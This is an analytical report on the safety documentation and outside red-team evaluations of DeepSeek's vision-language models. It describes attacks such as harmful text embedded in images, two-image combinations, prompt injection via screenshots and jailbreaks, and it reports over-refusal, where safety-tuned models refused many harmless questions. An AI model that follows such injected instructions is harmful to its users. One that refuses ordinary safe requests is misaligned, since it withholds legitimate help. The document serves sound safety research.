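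DeepSeek follows the earlier pattern on the model card for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, the smallest version. It advises users to keep the temperature (which controls how random the output is) at 0.7 or lower because higher values reduce quality, but it gives no comparable advice about risks. The licence is the same as before, so its eleven restrictions also apply to these weights.

### Does a small research model need a safety report?

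There is a fair case that the report does not need to say more about safety. A technical report is meant to explain how a model works, and Lu and colleagues do this in considerable detail. A 7B model that answered only about a third of college-level questions correctly is unlikely to teach a competent criminal much. Many risks also depend on the application. An insurance software firm, for example, knows its forms better than DeepSeek does and is better placed to test the model on them. And because the weights are public, outside researchers can run safety tests without DeepSeek's help, which is harder when a model is only on a company's servers.

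This defence would be stronger if DeepSeek had presented the model as a research prototype, but Lu and colleagues promote it for "real-world applications" and praise its performance as a chatbot, and the company permits commercial use. A model can also cause the harms most specific to images without college-level knowledge. It can follow an injected instruction, misread the dose on a medicine label or make unfounded claims about a stranger's character from a photograph.

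Small models are also the easiest for people to run on their own. According to Wu and colleagues, the smallest DeepSeek-VL2, called Tiny, needs a single graphics processor with 10 GB of memory. DeepSeek's sample code for it leaves the system prompt, where a developer can put standing instructions, empty. The code has no filter either, so anyone who copies it relies only on whatever caution the model learned in training. Hugging Face's counter has shown 585,822 downloads of Tiny in a month. Automated systems can fetch the same files many times, so this isn't a count of users, but it is a lot of downloads for a model whose makers describe their safety testing in half a sentence.

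Lu and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V, a type of report that describes a model's risks and what OpenAI has done about them. They cite it only to identify the competing model, but they evidently knew of the format. OpenAI was releasing a far more capable model as a commercial product, so it would be unreasonable to expect an equally extensive document for a 7B model.

A much shorter safety evaluation would still have been useful and easy to produce. DeepSeek had a safety category and a test set organized by use. A page with fifty safety prompts, the share the model handled badly and a few of its answers would have given the insurance software firm a starting point. Such a page matters more when the weights are released, because DeepSeek cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded. The case for publishing at least that much seems clearly stronger than the case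 against.

### DeepSeek's later documentation

DeepSeek has since disclosed more about how it screens training data. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) assessed the company for their December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on what they make public. Their *DeepSeek Transparency Report* draws on DeepSeek's policy pages and the supplement to the *Nature* paper about its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek earned four of the fifteen points on the first fifteen indicators, which all concern data.

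Two of the four points were for DeepSeek's account of how it processes training data and why. DeepSeek says it filters out hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible infringements, and that it combines algorithms with manual review to reduce bias. Lu and colleagues describe nothing of this kind for DeepSeek-VL. Stanford CRFM gave no point for the indicator on how the company carries out these methods, so outsiders know what DeepSeek tries to remove but have little basis for judging how well it succeeds.

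The DeepSeek-VL report is more informative about books than the *Nature* supplement, since it at least names Anna's Archive. In the supplement, DeepSeek states that R1's base model was trained on web pages and e-books, but the Stanford assessors note that DeepSeek does not make clear whether it crawled the e-books or took them from existing datasets.

V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek's newest model that accepts images, has 552 billion parameters, nearly 80 times as many as the larger DeepSeek-VL, so its developer could not use small size as an excuse. In its September 2026 announcement, DeepSeek highlights the model's results on agent benchmarks and the lower cost of running agents with it. Prompt injection is much more serious for an agent than it was for a chatbot in March 2024, because an agent that follows an instruction in a screenshot may then delete a file or send it to someone.

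## Does a vision-language model keep the safety training of its text model?

Wu and colleagues attribute the lack of serious harmful output in their tests of DeepSeek-VL2 to the text-only DeepSeek Chat model it came from, which they say was already safe. If they are right, that is also reassuring about DeepSeek-VL, which DeepSeek built from an earlier text model. Outsiders can test both assumptions behind this reasoning, that the text model is safe and that it stays safe when the input includes pictures.

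### How safety could reach the new models

A vision-language model would inherit safety training most directly by starting from the weights of a chat model that already refuses harmful requests. DeepSeek did not do this for either model. Lu and colleagues started from an intermediate checkpoint (a copy saved during training) of DeepSeek's pretrained text model, and Wu and colleagues from pretrained models with 3, 16 and 27 billion parameters.

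Any deliberate safety training must therefore have come mainly from the fine-tuning data. For DeepSeek-VL, it would have come from the text-only conversations from DeepSeek-LLM, which made up nearly half of the mixture, and from the in-house examples. An unknown number of the in-house examples concerned safety. For DeepSeek-VL2, the team reused text conversations from DeepSeek-V2, a later text model, and added public instruction datasets.

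The vision-language models thus learned from some of the same examples as the chat models, which is a weaker link than sharing their weights. Anything a chat model learned after supervised fine-tuning, for instance from human preferences, would carry over to a vision-language model only if the chat model had written some of the examples.

### Why an image can get past a refusal

Suppose fine-tuning on text has taught a model to refuse written requests for help with breaking into a neighbour's house. A user then uploads a photograph of the neighbour's front door and asks, "How do I open this without a key?" Someone who is locked out could ask the same question. The model has to combine the words with the picture to recognise the problem, and its text-only training included no examples of this.

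Another explanation concerns the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. In a safety-trained text model, harmful and harmless requests produce activations that a boundary can separate fairly well. According to *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025), adding an image shifts the activations towards the harmless side, so most requests with images end up there whether or not they are harmful. *VLM-Guard* (2025) argues that images and text occupy separate regions of the model's internal space, and that this gap blurs the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

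Both papers propose correcting the activations while the model runs. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) instead proposes narrowing the gap during pretraining. DeepSeek-VL's long joint pretraining may have narrowed it somewhat, but that is a guess.

### What safety fine-tuning restores, and what it costs

DeepSeek's approach relies on safety training on text carrying over to images. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025), Ding, Li and colleagues tested this on three other models. They fine-tuned one copy of each on text-only safety examples and another on VLGuard, a dataset of 2,000 unsafe and 1,000 harmless examples with images. They then used FigStep, a test that puts harmful requests as writing inside an image next to a harmless text prompt, to measure the attack success rate, which is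 the share of harmful requests that a model complies with.

Text-only training worked much better on some models than on others. It reduced the attack success rate of LLaVA-1.5-13B from 50.0% to 3.6%, but that of InternVL2.5-8B only from 38.8% to 30.6%. Qwen2-VL-7B ended at 18.8%. Its starting figure of 58.53% may be a copying error, because it is identical to the model's score on an unrelated benchmark in the same table. Training with images reduced the rate to zero for all three models.

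The training behind this success also made the model refuse many safe questions. Ding and colleagues tested it with questions that are safe with one picture and dangerous with another, such as how to light a barbecue, shown with either a garden or the inside of a tent. After training with images, InternVL2.5 refused 42.5% of the safe questions. It refused 48.7% when the researchers replaced the picture with a blank white one, so it had partly learned to refuse any question that came with a picture. In most of the unsafe examples it was trained on from VLGuard, the reply was a short apology.

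When the researchers rewrote those answers to explain the danger, InternVL2.5 handled 88.3% of the safe situations correctly, compared with 63.3% after the original training and 99.7% before any training. It still recognized only 35.4% of the dangerous ones. After text-only training, it recognized 1.0% of them, slightly below the 3.0% it recognized before any training.

*Safety Mirage* (2025) traces part of the problem to ordinary safety fine-tuning, which taught models to associate features of the text with refusal. Attack success and wrongful refusals both stayed high when the researchers blurred the images or changed their colours.

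Newer work achieves a better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning raised refusals of harmful questions on one test from 78.0% to 92.9%. When the task was to locate something in the picture instead of answering in words, refusals rose from 9.7% to 96.5%. Wrongful refusals on a separate test also rose, from 15.3% to 24.7%. The paper contrasts this with an experiment by Rong and colleagues, in which VLGuard training raised wrongful refusals on the same test from 21.0% to 95.0% in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The 9.7% figure matters for DeepSeek-VL2, which can also locate things in pictures, because a model that refuses in conversation may still point to what the user wants.

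### Outside tests of DeepSeek-VL

The most informative test of DeepSeek-VL came two years after its release, in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The team assembled 2,939 harmful requests and tested 16 models. DeepSeek-VL could attempt 2,320 of the requests, since the rest involved creating or editing images. The team tested the base and chat versions of the 7B model, but not the 1.3B model. They used another AI model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to judge whether each answer was unsafe given the user's intent.

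The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers:

| Kind of request | Requests | DeepSeek-VL 7B base | DeepSeek-VL 7B chat | DeepSeek-LLM 7B chat | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text, no image | 630 | 34.1 | 2.1 | 7.9 | 1.0 |
| Harmful text, harmless image | 454 | 36.1 | 28.2 | – | 4.0 |
| Harmless text, harmful image | 467 | 63.2 | 14.6 | – | 7.9 |
| Harmful text and image | 455 | 23.7 | 11.6 | – | 11.4 |
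| Harmful only in combination | 314 | 10.8 | 8.0 | – | 6.7 |

Across all five kinds of request, the chat model gave unsafe answers 12.4% of the time, compared with 5.8% for Qwen2.5-VL and 4.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

*DeepSight* (2026), a paper on a safety-testing toolkit, concludes that adding vision significantly weakens a model's existing defences. On text alone, however, DeepSeek-VL's chat model gave fewer unsafe answers than DeepSeek-LLM's chat model, even though it had not started from that model's weights. Fine-tuning data can evidently teach refusals quite well.

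The result in the second row is much worse. The chat model gave an unsafe answer more than a quarter of the time, even though the picture in these requests is harmless and the harmful part is in the text, where text-based training ought to help most.

The two rows use different prompts, so the difference between 2.1% and 28.2% does not measure the effect of adding a picture. The base model did about equally badly on both sets, which is rough evidence that they are similarly difficult. Fine-tuning removed 94% of the unsafe answers to text-only requests, but only 22% of those to requests with a harmless picture. Explicit refusals of the requests with a picture fell from 33.3% to 19.8%.

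This pattern fits the idea that any image, even a harmless one, makes the model more likely to treat a request as safe. Another possible explanation is that DeepSeek-VL learned to answer helpfully whenever a request includes an image, because most of the image examples in its fine-tuning data came from general question-and-answer sets. Qwen2.5-VL, a model of similar size, did far better on the same requests, at 4.0%.

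DeepSeek-VL is somewhat cautious with harmful images. Fine-tuning reduced the share of unsafe answers to these images from 63.2% to 14.6%, and the chat model explicitly refused 49.0% of the requests. The in-house safety examples may have contributed, but the test cannot separate their effect from that of the other data.

The 8.0% in the last row is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the chat model refused only about one of the 314 requests. It may have answered the others carefully, or it may have missed the dangerous connection and said something harmless, in which case it appeared safe only because it was too weak to help.

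The choice of judge also affects the results. Qwen3-VL-8B's verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 94.4% of cases. When Peng and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a much larger judge, the unsafe share across all models rose from 23.3% to 31.2%, but on text-only requests it barely changed (21.7% to 22.2%). They write that their original results are unlikely to overestimate safety, but the higher unsafe share under the larger judge suggests that they do. DeepSeek-VL's unsafe rates with images are probably somewhat too low. The team did not measure how often DeepSeek-VL wrongly refuses legitimate users.

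Two vision-language models built on the same text model can differ widely in safety. DeepSeek built Janus-Pro on the same 7B text model as DeepSeek-VL, but Janus-Pro gave unsafe answers to 34.0% of the text-only requests, about sixteen times DeepSeek-VL's rate. Peng and colleagues suspect that learning to generate images as well as interpret them weakened Janus-Pro's safety. Different fine-tuning data could also be responsible.

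### Outside tests of DeepSeek-VL2

Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, tested the largest DeepSeek-VL2 model on requests from two public collections, covering 13 kinds of risk. They give the total as 1,300 requests in one place and as 750 for each of two attack types in another. One attack type puts the harmful content in the image as text, and the other uses a picture of something related to the request.

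The written attacks succeeded about 20 percentage points more often on average. Their highest success rates were 40% for economic harm and 38% for fraud. With the other type, even relatively vulnerable categories such as health and legal advice reached only 4% to 6%. But the model often responded to these attacks with meaningless strings of words or symbols, which the judges counted as safe. Ying and colleagues rightly warn that the low figures do not reflect the model's true level of safety. They also tested no other vision-language model that answers in text, so their results cannot show whether DeepSeek-VL2 was unusually weak.

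Ding and colleagues did include comparison models. Each of their requests consists of a neutral question and two images that together imply something harmful. In the easy set, the images contain something visibly dangerous. In the hard set, each image is harmless by itself, such as a camera and a bedroom that together suggest secret filming. A third set uses real photographs instead of generated images. GPT-4o judged the answers, giving these attack success rates in percent:

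| Model | Easy (1,675 requests) | Hard (510) | Real photographs (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 88.1 | 87.1 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.0 | 89.4 | 81.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 80.1 | 84.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2 | 65.3 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.3 | 39.4 | 21.0 |

DeepSeek-VL2 was fairly typical of the open models of its time. It gave a plain refusal to 0.5% of the easy requests and none of the hard ones. Ding and colleagues classed almost none of its answers as irrelevant or incomplete, so the nonsense that Ying and colleagues saw may have come from their prompts or how they ran the model.

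An attack success rate means little without the name of the test, as the gap between 88% and 4% shows. *REVAL* (2025), an evaluation of many vision-language models, also found that the rate varied widely by test. The average was below 50% on MM-SafetyBench, one of the two collections that Ying and colleagues used, and above 89% on FigStep.

Neither team tested storytelling, so the results do not contradict what Wu and colleagues observed in their internal testing. But they do undermine the explanation, because DeepSeek-VL2 would not have complied with almost nine in ten of the two-image requests if safety carried over reliably from the text model.

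The text models were also less safe than the explanation implies. Ying and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, which came out in the same month as DeepSeek-VL2, on prompts based on China's safety requirements for generative AI. Between 4.5% and 21.1% of its answers were unsafe, depending on the category and language. When they added established jailbreak techniques, the rate reached 95% to 100% in many categories. V3 is newer than the model that supplied DeepSeek-VL2's text conversations, so this is only indirect evidence about the source of DeepSeek-VL2's safety.

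### What happens after the download

All these results describe the weights as DeepSeek published them, and anyone who downloads the weights can change them. Even a small dataset can change a model's behaviour considerably. Ding and colleagues used 4,500 examples to reduce InternVL2.5's attack success rate on the easy two-image requests from 80.1% to 0.2%. The training and test data came from the same process, which makes that result look better than it should, and the share of safe situations the model handled correctly fell from 99.7% to 87.7%.

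A user can also train the model to refuse less. This can happen by accident too. Peng and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that fine-tuning can make a vision-language model forget its safety training. An insurance software firm that adapts DeepSeek-VL to read claim forms would therefore have to test its own version, even if the original had passed every test.
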